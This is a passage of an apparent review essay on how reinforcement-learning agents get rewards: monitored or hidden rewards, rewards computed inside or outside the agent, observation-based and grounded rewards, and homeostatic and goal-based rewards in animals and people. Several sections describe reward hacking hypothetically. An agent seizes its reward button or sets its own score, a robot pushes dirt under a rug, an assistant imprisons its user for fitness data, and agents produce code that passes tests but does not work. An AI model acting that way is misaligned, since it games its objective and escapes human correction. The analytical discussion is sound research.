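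They tested the method on several small grid problems with five monitors. One monitor hid non-zero rewards at random half the time. The others required the agent to accept a penalty each time it observed the reward, press a button, find the one available expert among several, or complete a correct sequence of penalized actions. Over 100 runs per problem, only the new method found the optimal policy in a large majority of runs on every problem. Plain optimism did very well in deterministic environments with fully visible rewards, as expected from theory, but hiding half of the rewards at random was enough to make it settle on worse policies.

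Kazemipour and colleagues designed an algorithm to spend less effort on visiting every state and action equally. It learns a model of the environment and of the monitor. In some episodes it pursues rewards, treating any it has never seen as the lowest possible. It alternates these with episodes in which it tries to see those rewards. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it uses the highest plausible chance of success, 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, this chance is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying to see rewards that are probably invisible.

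They also prove the first limit on how long learning can take in a Monitored MDP. With high probability, the number of steps on which the policy is more than ε worse than the minimax-optimal one is at most of the order of

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor reveals a reward. A monitor that reveals rewards one time in twenty makes this limit twenty times as high as one that always reveals them. Kazemipour and colleagues show for a simpler problem that essentially no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ρ.

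In experiments, their algorithm clearly outperformed the earlier exploration method on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and matched it on the other five. When the researchers gave it a correct model of a monitor that worked only 5% of the time, it needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the minimax-optimal policy. In the test with permanently hidden rewards, the affected cells had a reward of −10, the worst possible value, so the algorithm's pessimistic assumption happened to be correct. The earlier method kept visiting these cells, partly because its reward model started from random guesses. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method would also eventually learn to avoid them if its initial guesses were pessimistic.

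### Guessing rewards from appearances

All of these algorithms store rewards in tables and treat states as unrelated. A neural network can estimate a reward it has never seen from states that look similar. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a robot that waters eight plants on a 10×10 grid, a problem with more than 10¹⁸ states. In one experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The network learned from that half and watered the plants on the right about as well as those on the left, although the problem is formally unsolvable because the data could not rule out that watering on the right was harmful.

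In the next experiment, the unmonitored half contained cacti, and the robot lost a point for watering one. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them at a similar rate.

In another experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the monitored half and unfamiliar plants in the other. They trained 500 reward models and optimised cautious policies for the worst of several randomly chosen models. With the ordinary reward model, the robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. With the cautious policies, it watered that type about a fifth as often and the familiar plants somewhat more often. Nothing in the robot's data showed whether the unfamiliar plants needed water, so the reduction reflects caution rather than better knowledge of the plants.

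### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees a reward only if it asks for it, and each request carries a penalty. Parisi and colleagues point out that this is a special case of a Monitored MDP where the agent has a dedicated action for asking, the penalty is fixed and the answer is always correct.

The difficulty is deciding when observing a reward is worth the penalty. Suppose an agent can choose at every step between a familiar action that earns 0.5 and an unfamiliar one that is equally likely to earn 1 every time or 0 every time. Each observation subtracts 0.2 from the return, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without observing, the agent's expected return is 5 whichever action it takes. If it tries the unfamiliar action once and observes the result, it expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on that step. Its return from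 the next step on is 10 if it saw a 1, or 5 if it saw a 0 and went back to the familiar action. The total expected return is 0.3 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.05, and observing would be worthwhile for any penalty below 2.25. An optimistic agent would never observe the reward, because it already assumes that the unfamiliar action earns 1.

This calculation is easy because one look at the reward removes all the uncertainty. With noisy rewards and many actions, the agent has to consider every possible sequence of looks and results. Krueger and colleagues regard the exact calculation as intractable even for bandit problems, and use heuristics instead.

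### Inferring the reward from unlabelled feedback

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), by Xie, Langford and colleagues, introduces a model in which the agent never sees the reward, even on request. The agent sees a context, chooses an action and receives a feedback vector, a list of numbers that might encode a facial expression or a brain signal. The reward is either 0 or 1, and nobody tells the agent which feedback means success. It has to learn a policy and a way of decoding the feedback at the same time.

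This is possible if the feedback depends on the context and action only through the reward. Formally, the feedback y is independent of the context x and the action a once the reward r is fixed. If an action succeeds with probability q, its feedback then follows the distribution

P(y | x, a) = q P(y | r = 1) + (1 − q) P(y | r = 0)

Every action in every context therefore produces a mixture of the same two kinds of feedback, and only the proportions vary. The agent can look for a decoder that separates the two kinds and a policy that changes the proportions as much as possible.

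An agent that can distinguish two kinds of feedback still needs to know which kind means success. For example, an agent might have to name handwritten digits and hear one of two unlabelled sounds after each guess. Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so a good policy can raise the frequency of the "right" sound from 10% to nearly 100%. The "wrong" sound already follows 90% of random guesses, so no policy can raise its frequency by more than 10 percentage points. An agent that knows random guesses mostly fail can therefore identify the sound that means success. If random guesses succeeded half the time, either sound could equally well mean success.

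Full independence is a strong assumption, because a person's reaction often reflects what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie et al., 2022) lets the feedback depend on the action, and requires only that it be independent of the context given the action and reward. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Maghakian et al., 2022), which addresses recommender systems, instead lets the feedback depend on the context, because users may differ in how they express satisfaction.

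### Rewards that only an experiment can estimate

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, starts from goals whose results the agent may never see. For example, someone in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa usually does not see whom the donation saves. The natural model is a POMDP in which the reward depends on the hidden state and the agent does not receive the reward. But Kosoy shows that learning can be impossible in this model, even if the agent knows the reward function and can always undo its mistakes.

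The example has a starting state with reward 0.5, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. There are two actions. In one world, action a₊ always leads to the good state and a₋ to the bad one, and in the other world it is the reverse. The agent receives the same observation at every step, so it never finds out which world it is in, however long it acts. If both worlds are equally likely, any policy has an expected reward of 0.5 per step, for a return of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that knew which world it was in would get a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5.

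Kosoy attributes the problem to assigning different rewards to states that no experiment can distinguish. The solution is to replace the hidden state with an instrumental state, which consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. The good and bad states in the example have the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. Kosoy's instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state, with the further condition that mixtures get averages:

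R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν)

The left side is the reward for a state that behaves exactly like μ with probability p and otherwise like ν. No experiment can distinguish such a state from a lottery between μ and ν, so its reward must equal the lottery's expected reward. The reward function must also be continuous.

Kosoy proves that every such reward function corresponds to an experiment. The agent follows some policy that is certain to end and scores the resulting history, and the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to check the result, but opening it sets the machinery moving at random and ruins the paperclips, so the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it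 learned from earlier checks.

This restriction is closely related to the condition under which a predictive state representation can express a reward function. Baisero and Amato consider it a defect if the representation cannot distinguish a loaded carrier from an unloaded one, since the task depends on the load. Kosoy holds that a reward that depends only on the present state should not differ between states with identical futures. A more general version lets the reward also depend on the agent's history. That would cover the carrier, whose past movements reveal whether it has a load, but Kosoy warns that if the reward can depend on history freely enough, any behaviour is optimal for some reward.

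Kosoy also derives an upper bound on the average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start, when the learning agent sees the state but does not know its reward. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but has to weigh them to find out which metal is heavier. The bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when rewards are visible. If 1 − γ is 0.001, the cube root is 0.1 and the square root is about 0.03. The bound also increases with the expected length of the experiment.

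### What the agent has to assume

In both Kosoy's example and the hopeless Monitored MDP, two possible worlds produce the same data whatever the agent does, but have different optimal policies. More exploration can't show the agent which world it is in, so something other than data has to rule one out. An agent can learn without ever seeing a reward, but only with a correct assumption about how its observations depend on the reward.

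The agent often cannot check that assumption. If a monitor reports a penalty of 10 as a penalty of 1, its readings are the same as those of an accurate monitor in a world where the penalty is 1. Likewise, the watering robot's data from the left half of the room fit both a world where similar plants need similar care and one where the right half follows different rules. The agent's designer has to know that the assumption holds, and that it will keep holding if the agent can interfere with its own feedback.

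Parisi and colleagues suggest that learning may not require a truthful monitor, because some changes to the reward leave the best policy the same. In a task that never ends, a monitor that added 5 to every reading would do no harm, because it would raise every policy's return by the same amount. Limiting all readings to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning, is more dangerous. In the example with places A, B and C, it makes the trip that loses 8 points look just as good as the one that breaks even.

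## Whether the reward is computed inside or outside the agent

When someone touches a hot stove, their own nervous system produces pain in response to the heat. The third assumption, that something outside the agent computes the reward, is therefore false for every animal if read literally. Sutton and Barto accept that animals compute rewards inside their bodies but still count those rewards as external, which is consistent only because what they call the agent is much smaller than a body.

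### A boundary drawn by control

Their general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. Under this rule, a robot's motors, joints and sensors are part of the environment, as are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The cleaning robot's camera, brushes and battery would also be part of the environment, and the agent would be only the part that chooses actions and learns from the results.

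The reward computation is external because it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know how the reward is computed. Sutton and Barto compare this to a Rubik's cube, which a person can fully understand and still be unable to solve. A cleaning robot could store and read the full code of its reward function, and the function would still belong to the robot's environment.

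The boundary between agent and environment can also be drawn in different places. Sutton and Barto give the example of driving, where the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles or choices of where to go. They leave it as an exercise whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these. In practice, they say, choosing the states, actions and rewards of a task determines the boundary. A complicated robot may even contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. If the high-level agent also computed the lower-level agent's rewards, they would come from outside the lower-level agent but inside the robot.

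Sutton and Barto's rule has a weakness: it counts a reward as external if the agent can't change it "arbitrarily", even if the reward is easy to manipulate. A robot that covers its camera lens can raise its score, but it can't set the score to any number it likes. The rule therefore treats this reward as outside the agent, just like rewards that the robot can influence only by cleaning.

### An agent that scores what it observes

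The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued in an essay for the opposite convention, in which the world only changes state and the agent translates what it observes into a reward. Under this convention, the cleaning robot sweeps, the room changes, the camera sends an image, and the robot's own code turns the image into the number that its learning rule uses.

Computing the reward inside the agent is closer to what happens physically, since objects like floors don't produce rewards. It also lets two agents share an environment without sharing a goal. A cleaning robot and a cat can be in the same room and assign it different rewards, whereas a standard MDP has a single reward function and would need a second one for the cat. This approach also handles rewards that come from outside, as when a person presses a button, because the agent can observe the button press and translate it into a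 1.

Legg and Hutter reached a related view in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), where they sought a way to test the intelligence of any agent. Such a test has to give the agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and some agents, such as dogs, would not understand a goal explained in words. Legg and Hutter therefore add a channel that carries a single number, generated by the environment, to indicate how good the agent's situation is. An examiner can then set any task by specifying an environment.

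This causes a problem when Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1. A game of chess can meet this condition, but it seems unreasonable to demand it of the universe. They reply that a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. Strictly speaking, they write, reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and in humans this interpretation is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot.

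Legg and Hutter then consider making the reward part of the agent. They object that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which would make the framework meaningless. Humans can't easily do this, they note, at least without drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. The most accurate model would therefore have three components: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent. For simplicity, Legg and Hutter treat the goal system as part of the environment. This fits what Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the "environment spotlight", the field's tendency to model environments rather than agents.

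Legg and Hutter warn about an agent that controls its reward. But an agent can compute rewards from observations without controlling the computation, and then it often doesn't matter whether the computation happens inside or outside the agent.

### When the location makes no difference

Suppose the reward is a fixed function f of the history, which here means all the actions and observations so far. In the outside version, the environment sends an observation and the number f(h) at every step. In the inside version, it sends only the observation, and a module in the agent computes f(h). Every policy then has the same expected return in both versions, for the following reasons:

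1. Both versions allow the same behaviour. A policy in the outside version may use past rewards as inputs, but each of them is f applied to an earlier part of the history. A policy in the inside version can compute the same numbers and choose the same actions with the same probabilities. Conversely, any policy from the inside version also works outside, because a policy can ignore the rewards it receives.
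2. Every history has the same probability in both versions. This probability is the product, over all steps, of

   e(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁)

   where e is the environment's probability of producing the next observation and π is the policy's probability of choosing the action. Moving f changes neither.
3. Along any given history, both versions produce the same rewards, f(h₁), f(h₂) and so on, and therefore the same return. Averaging equal returns with equal probabilities gives equal expected returns.

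Since this holds for every policy, the best policies are the same. A learning rule that receives the same numbers in the same order also makes the same changes to the policy.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, it makes little difference where the reward is computed. The environment sends one of four pairs: cold with a reward of 0, warm with 1, hot with 0.3, or roasting with 0. An agent with a copy of this table could receive just the word "warm" and look up the 1. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define the reward as a function of the history and explicitly leave open whether it is implemented as a function inside the agent or as a number that arrives with each observation. They say the choice does not affect their framework.

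Where the reward is computed can still matter for convenience. A robot that carries f on board can score remembered or imagined images, which helps with planning. This isn't possible with an evaluator that scores only what has happened.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The proof requires that the agent has all the inputs to f, that f stays the same, and that the policy cannot choose f.

In Kosoy's example of two indistinguishable worlds, the agent can't see the state that determines its reward. If it has to compute the reward from its uninformative observations, it never learns which action leads to the good state, and its expected return stays at 5. If an evaluator that can see the state sends the reward, the agent has to guess only once, and its expected return rises to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.05.

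An agent that knows the transition and observation probabilities can always replace a hidden reward with its expected value given the history. This does not change the expected return of a policy that doesn't use the reward signal as an input, so POMDP planners can work without receiving rewards. However, the agent loses the evidence that the actual rewards would have given it, and in Kosoy's example this evidence is worth 4.05 points.

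The equivalence also fails if f changes and the agent doesn't find out. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner starts working from home, and the noise raises the penalty for a sweep from half a point to 6 points. The best policy is now never to sweep, which has an expected return of 5.26 starting in a clean room. A robot that still uses the old function keeps sweeping whenever the room is dirty, and its expected return is now only 4.22. If the owner told the robot about the change, the message would become part of the history, and a fixed function of the history could take it into account.

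The most serious failure occurs when the policy can choose the reward. If the robot can set its own score to 1 at every step, it can get a return of 10 whatever it does to the room, so no way of treating the room earns more than any other. Legg and Hutter warn about this kind of agent.

An agent can compute its reward without being able to choose it. People's bodies compute their pain, for example, but people can't decide to feel none. Similarly, a robot's reward function can run on the same processor as its policy, provided the policy can't alter the code. Sutton and Barto's rule and Goldberg's convention are therefore less opposed than they seem, because Sutton and Barto require that the agent not be able to choose its reward, while Goldberg puts the computation in the agent.

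A reward computed outside the agent can still depart from what the designer intended. If a person grades the room from the robot's own camera images, anything hidden from the robot is hidden from the person too. People also change their minds, and an agent may be able to influence them.

### The boundary and the optimum

Whether the agent has all the inputs to f depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment. Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. A modeller can treat the shrinking as part of the agent, which then observes full screens, or as part of the environment, which then sends small images. The optimal value function gives the expected return of taking a certain action in a certain state and acting optimally from then on. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment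 Boundary* that this function generally differs between the two boundaries. Many algorithms still behave the same either way, because the network receives the same small images.

The mathematical guarantees for those algorithms can still change. Jiang demonstrates this with a one-step problem. The learner gets context A or B with equal probability, and its only action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Its only function for predicting rewards gives 0.5 in both contexts. The problem can also be described with a single context in which the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a function that predicts 0.5. The learner cannot distinguish the two descriptions because its function treats A and B alike.

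A standard analysis guarantees that the learned policy has an expected reward of at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

Here v* is the best achievable expected reward, which is 0.5 in both descriptions. C depends on how well the data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 when there is only one action. The error due to limited data is ε, which Jiang sets to 0 in the example, and ε′ is the average squared difference between the true expected rewards and the learner's best available function.

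With a single context, the true expected reward is 0.5, the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. With two contexts, the prediction is off by 0.5 in each, so ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because the reward can't be lower than 0. The learner has only one action, so it gets 0.5 on average under both descriptions.

Jiang addresses this by stating the assumptions only in terms of the values of the learner's functions, averaged over data that its policies would naturally produce. The function's average prediction then only needs to match the average reward, and the function must meet a condition on squared errors that ensures the algorithm can find it. The prediction of 0.5 passes in both descriptions, with the same guarantee of 0.5.

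The best achievable reward can depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Suppose two contexts, A and B, are equally likely, and one action earns 1 only in A while another earns 1 only in B. An agent that can distinguish the contexts can always earn 1, but one that cannot will earn 0.5 on average. The boundary determines which policies are available for comparison, but doesn't change what any particular policy earns.

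Jiang's example draws the boundary between agent and environment within the processing of observations, regardless of where the reward comes from, but the choice of boundary affects whether a module inside the agent could compute the reward. If the agent observes the context, the reward is a fixed function of its observation, and such a module could compute it. If A and B look the same to the agent, the reward is a coin toss that the module could not reproduce. A designer could give the reward module the full screen and the policy only the small image. Both would run on the same machine, but the rewards could then give the policy information that is missing from its observations.

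### Rewards that grade only what the agent sees

If the agent computes its reward from its latest observation, the designer has to say which observations are good. Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, argues that this may be impossible even with a perfect judge of images. A wise and moral person who could study each image from the agent's camera for as long as they liked still couldn't rate a completely black one without knowing what else was going on. An image of people dying might be real or perfectly faked. Many states of the world produce the same image, and the rating has to be the same for all of them.

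Sometimes no reward function for images makes the intended behaviour the only optimal one. Suppose the cleaning robot can either put dirt in the bin, which takes two steps, or push it under the rug, which takes one. Its camera shows only whether there is dirt in view. If clean images score higher than dirty ones, the rug is better because it produces a clean image one step sooner. If dirty images score higher, leaving the dirt where it is is optimal. If both score the same, every policy is equally good.

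A function that rewards blue pixels might lead an agent to look at blue objects, but the agent would get more reward by showing itself solid blue images forever, if it can. A reader's summary of the essay gives the example of a robot rewarded for having blue in view. The robot might do a good job of gathering the blue blocks in a room, but if it also has a paintbrush and blue paint, it might paint things blue instead. Turner concludes that whether a reward function is aligned depends on the particular environment, and that the designer has to consider everything the agent could do there.

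The argument has limits, most of which the essay acknowledges. It applies only to agents that plan far ahead and can find the optimal policy. In a fully observed environment the problem disappears, because there is always a reward function for which only the desired policy is optimal (Turner assumes a deterministic environment with finitely many states). Richer observations would probably reduce the problem. For example, a sharper camera might show the bulge in the rug. Scoring the last few images together would not help much, but the argument doesn't apply to methods in which people grade whole trajectories. Those graders would need a record of the robot's actions as well as the images, because the robot could wait for one step and then use the rug, producing the same sequence of images as if it had used the bin.

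Turner has since withdrawn the essay, arguing that it treats rewards as specifying goals, whereas in training they mainly change the agent. This objection undermines the essay as a prediction about trained agents. The claim about optimal policies still holds, and the rug example doesn't depend on how a policy was produced.

Another reader proposed applying the reward to the agent's internal model of the world instead of its images. If a robot has pushed dirt under the rug, its model should still include the dirt, so cases that look identical would differ in the model. The designer then has to build an accurate model and identify the good states in it. Turner doubted that the second task was feasible, using the example of an agent meant to produce as many diamonds as possible. Its model would need a representation that cleanly separates what people mean by diamonds from everything else. The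 reader conceded that an agent optimising without restraint would exploit even slight errors in that representation, but was more hopeful about fixing them, citing progress in making image classifiers harder to fool.

### Rewards from measured signals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens in the environment after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's might be exam results. Language models are commonly trained instead on human judgements of an output, made before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton object that an expert who rates a health assistant's advice this way can't reward a good strategy that experts underestimate, so the assistant can't get much beyond the expert's understanding.

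People can also provide grounded rewards. A user who eats a cake made from the assistant's recipe and reports whether it was tasty is measuring the recipe's result, while an expert who only reads the recipe is predicting it. A reward is grounded if the evaluator, whether a person or an instrument, has information about the outcome.

A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that is a neural network, which takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or it might be their exam result if they want to learn Spanish. The system then adjusts the network using the user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels,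 in which the agent maximises a combination of measured signals and the system adapts that combination to maximise the user's feedback.

While the network stays fixed, it makes no difference whether it is inside or outside the agent, provided the agent has access to the same record of interactions. The user's feedback complicates this, because it changes the reward function and the agent can influence that feedback. Silver and Sutton see these changes as a safety benefit, since they let people correct a bad reward function by trial and error. If an agent started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming the system, and acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They only sketch the proposal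 and do not test how well the correction would work.

Steven Byrnes replied that the proposal leaves the technical problem of alignment unsolved. In one of his examples, an assistant forces its user to do endless cardio training on pain of death, which would earn a high reward from a function of the user's fitness data. The function would be rewarding the assistant while it held the user prisoner, so the assistant would not have misunderstood its training or drawn a wrong conclusion from past rewards.

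Silver and Sutton could answer that the user's distress would change the reward function. Byrnes expects ordinary debugging to deal with many failures, including blatant lying and cheating, because developers can notice them and change the rewards. He also suggests a simple short-term solution in which people have a reward button and press it only once they are sure the agent's work has succeeded. The reward would then, by definition, be whatever the person wants, until the agent can get hold of the button.

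Another participant in the discussion thought that the problem might limit what agents can do before it makes them dangerous. An agent that exploits errors in its reward might write papers that look good but are wrong, or code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Developers would then have to solve the problem to get very capable agents. Byrnes answered that developers could withhold the reward until someone had confirmed that the code worked or the paper was correct. This makes rewards rare, but Byrnes expects developers to build agents that can learn from rare rewards anyway, as a step towards more general AI. The other participant objected that such checks are slow and expensive and remove much of the benefit of automating the work.

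Both sides think people can correct an agent's rewards for a while, but they disagree about how long and whether that is enough. Careful checks make the button a better measure of success, but they don't keep it out of the agent's reach. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the button is part of the environment only while the agent can't press it at will.

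## Rewards that depend on the agent's needs, beliefs and memory

The fourth assumption is that the reward depends only on the environment's state and the agent's action. Hunger is a counterexample, since the same slice of bread is more rewarding before dinner than after it. A modeller can satisfy the formal definition by adding hunger to the state, as Sutton and Barto do when they make a battery's charge the state of their can-collecting robot. Goals, beliefs and memories can go into the state too, but some of them make the state much larger.

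### Needs and the fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what an outcome does for the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose level, is one dimension of a space. The animal's internal state h is a point in that space, and the ideal point h* is called the setpoint. The drive measures how far the animal is from it:

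D(h) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over the regulated quantities, and n and m are free parameters. If an outcome changes the internal state from h to h + k, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(h) − D(h + k)

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of food and lacks nothing else has a drive of 9. One unit of food lowers the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 5. An animal only 1 unit short would get a reward of 1 from the same food, and an animal at its setpoint would get −1, because the food would push it past the ideal level.

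The reward for food also depends on the animal's other needs. If the hungry animal is also 4 units short of water, its drive is about 18.4, and one unit of food lowers it only to 16.5. The reward falls from 5 to 1.9, although neither the food nor the hunger has changed. Keramati and Gutkin show that an unrelated need reduces the value of food in this way whenever n > m > 1, as it does in many animal experiments. The same condition makes the animal avoid risk. Without the water deficit, two units of food would give the hungry animal a reward of 8, while an equal chance of one unit or three would give it 7 on average.

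Rewards of this kind have an unusual property when they are added up without discounting. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. Over T steps, the rewards are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. An animal whose drive goes from 4 straight to 0 and stays there collects a total of 4 over three steps. So does one whose drive rises from 4 to 8, stays at 8 for a step and then falls to 0, even if a drive of 8 is close to death.

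Discounting removes the tie. The drive D₁ now counts as −1 at the end of the first step and as +γ at the start of the second, which leaves −(1 − γ). The later drives work the same way, so the return is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so an animal maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of its later drives. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is still worth 4, but the detour through 8 is worth only 2.48. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising return and minimising this sum are equivalent for paths that end at the setpoint, and the same rearrangement works for endless paths if the drive stays bounded.

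They conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. The argument depends on rewarding the animal for changes in its drive. If the animal instead lost points equal to its current drive at every step, it would lose 0 points on the direct route and 16 on the detour, so it would prefer the direct route even without discounting. The proof therefore explains only why this particular reward needs a discount factor.

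The cancellation also limits an agent's total reward to its initial drive, D₀, because the drive is never negative. This holds however long the agent runs and however often its needs grow back. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) relies on this limit in an experiment with agents that can reset their own needs. Those agents start with three needs at 0.5 each, and the drive is the sum of their squares, so the limit is 0.75. The limit exists only because growing needs count as negative rewards. If a designer rewarded relief and ignored the growth, an agent could collect reward forever by repeatedly getting hungry and eating.

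Animals often act before they have a deficit, which a theory in which they only react to deficits has trouble explaining. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a cue followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In a simulation of the drive model, the agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced the sum of its later drives.

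### An estimate of what the body needs

The fall in drive comes too late to be the signal that animals learn from, because digestion takes time, whereas dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the effect of food or water from its taste and smell, and computes the reward from that estimate.

The proposal accounts for an older experiment on thirsty animals that could peck a key for water. One group received the water in the mouth, and another received the same amount directly in the stomach. The first group quickly learned to peck the key, but the second never did. Other groups received part of the water by each route. The animals stopped once the total was sufficient, regardless of route, so water in the stomach reduced their need without rewarding the action that had produced it.

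Even a reward based on the agent's own needs can therefore differ from the need itself. Animals will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin note that reward-seeking keeps the body stable only if the estimate is right on average.

They also model very palatable food by adding a bonus T to its reward. A simulated agent that started 50 units below its setpoint ended above it with access to such food, but not with access to ordinary food. If the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, a bonus of T for each portion of size k has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2k). The bonus also removes the limit on total reward, because the agent gets it with every portion.

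The Markov property is easy to restore here. Keramati and Gutkin let the animal learn over states that include its internal condition and the outside world. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* likewise treats bodily processes as part of the environment. This adds only a few variables, and their values recur, since an animal that has eaten gets hungry again and can use what it learned last time. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the animal knows its internal state exactly. If it perceives that state through noise, the problem becomes a POMDP, a formulation they suggest might help in studying anorexia.

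### Outcomes that are rewarding because someone wants them

People can learn from outcomes that meet no bodily need and have value only because they match a goal. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, combined a learning task with brain imaging and found that novel images could take the place of rewards. The images produced reward-like signals in dopaminergic circuits, which also respond to familiar rewards such as points. In the preprint, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), the goals were abstract fractal images that participants saw only once, so the images could not have acquired value through earlier pairings with money or food.

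*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) used a similar task to find out how much harder such rewards make learning. Participants saw six pictures, one at a time, and had to work out which of three keys was correct for each. In some blocks the feedback was "+1" or "+0". In others it was one of two fractal images, and a screen at the start of each trial showed which one was the goal.

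In the first experiment, 54 participants learned from the images but did better with points, by 0.41 standard deviations even in the easiest blocks, where the goal image never changed. Accuracy fell further as the number of image pairs in a block rose from one to four. Participants also had to press a separate key whenever a desired outcome appeared. They did this about equally well in every kind of block, so they could evidently tell whether they had reached the goal, even though they learned less from the images than from points.

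More pairs also meant that each image appeared less often, so the second experiment showed images equally often in both conditions. Its 51 participants saw eight geometric figures per block, which differed in shape, colour and fill. In the easy blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, marked all the goals. In the hard blocks, participants had to consider all three features to identify the goals. They learned better in the easy blocks, by 0.54 standard deviations. They also recognised the goals better there, but the difference in learning remained after Molinaro and Collins controlled for recognition errors.

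To explain this, Molinaro and Collins propose that people at first hold the goal in working memory, which they also need for learning the task. If the goals share a simple rule, people can store that rule in long-term memory and free up working memory. Molinaro and Collins leave open how the brain would do this. If they are right, it matters in practice where the reward is computed, because a person who computes their own reward has less capacity left to learn from it. The equivalence between rewards computed inside and outside the agent leaves out this effect.

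Goals also affect how people respond to ordinary points. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that the reward a person learns from is a mixture:

r′ = ω g + (1 − ω) r

Here r is the number of points, suitably scaled, g is 1 if the person chose the best option available and 0 otherwise, and ω sets the relative weight of r and g.

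To test this, they gave 50 participants two sets of three symbols. Each set had a symbol worth about 14 points, one worth about 50 and one worth about 86. Some trials offered all three symbols and others only two. The middle symbol of the first set appeared 20 times against the 14-point symbol, so choosing it was usually right. The middle symbol of the second set appeared 20 times against the 86-point symbol, so choosing it was wrong. After each choice, participants saw the points for every option, so they had enough information to learn that the two middle symbols were worth the same.

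In a later test with new pairings, participants chose the first middle symbol 57% of the time and the second 36% of the time. When choosing between the two, they picked the first 76% of the time. They estimated its value at 55.7 points and the other's at 38.9. Molinaro and Collins had preregistered these predictions, and they found the same pattern in a second sample of 55 people.

The main rival theory is that people rescale points to the range available in each context. Both sets had the same range, so rescaling would give the two middle symbols equal value. The theory can still explain the result if people treat each pair of symbols as a separate context. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a version that kept the unavailable third symbol and its points on the screen, to encourage participants to think of all three together. The preference remained, which makes the rival explanation less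 likely, though the experiment can't show how participants mentally divided up the task.

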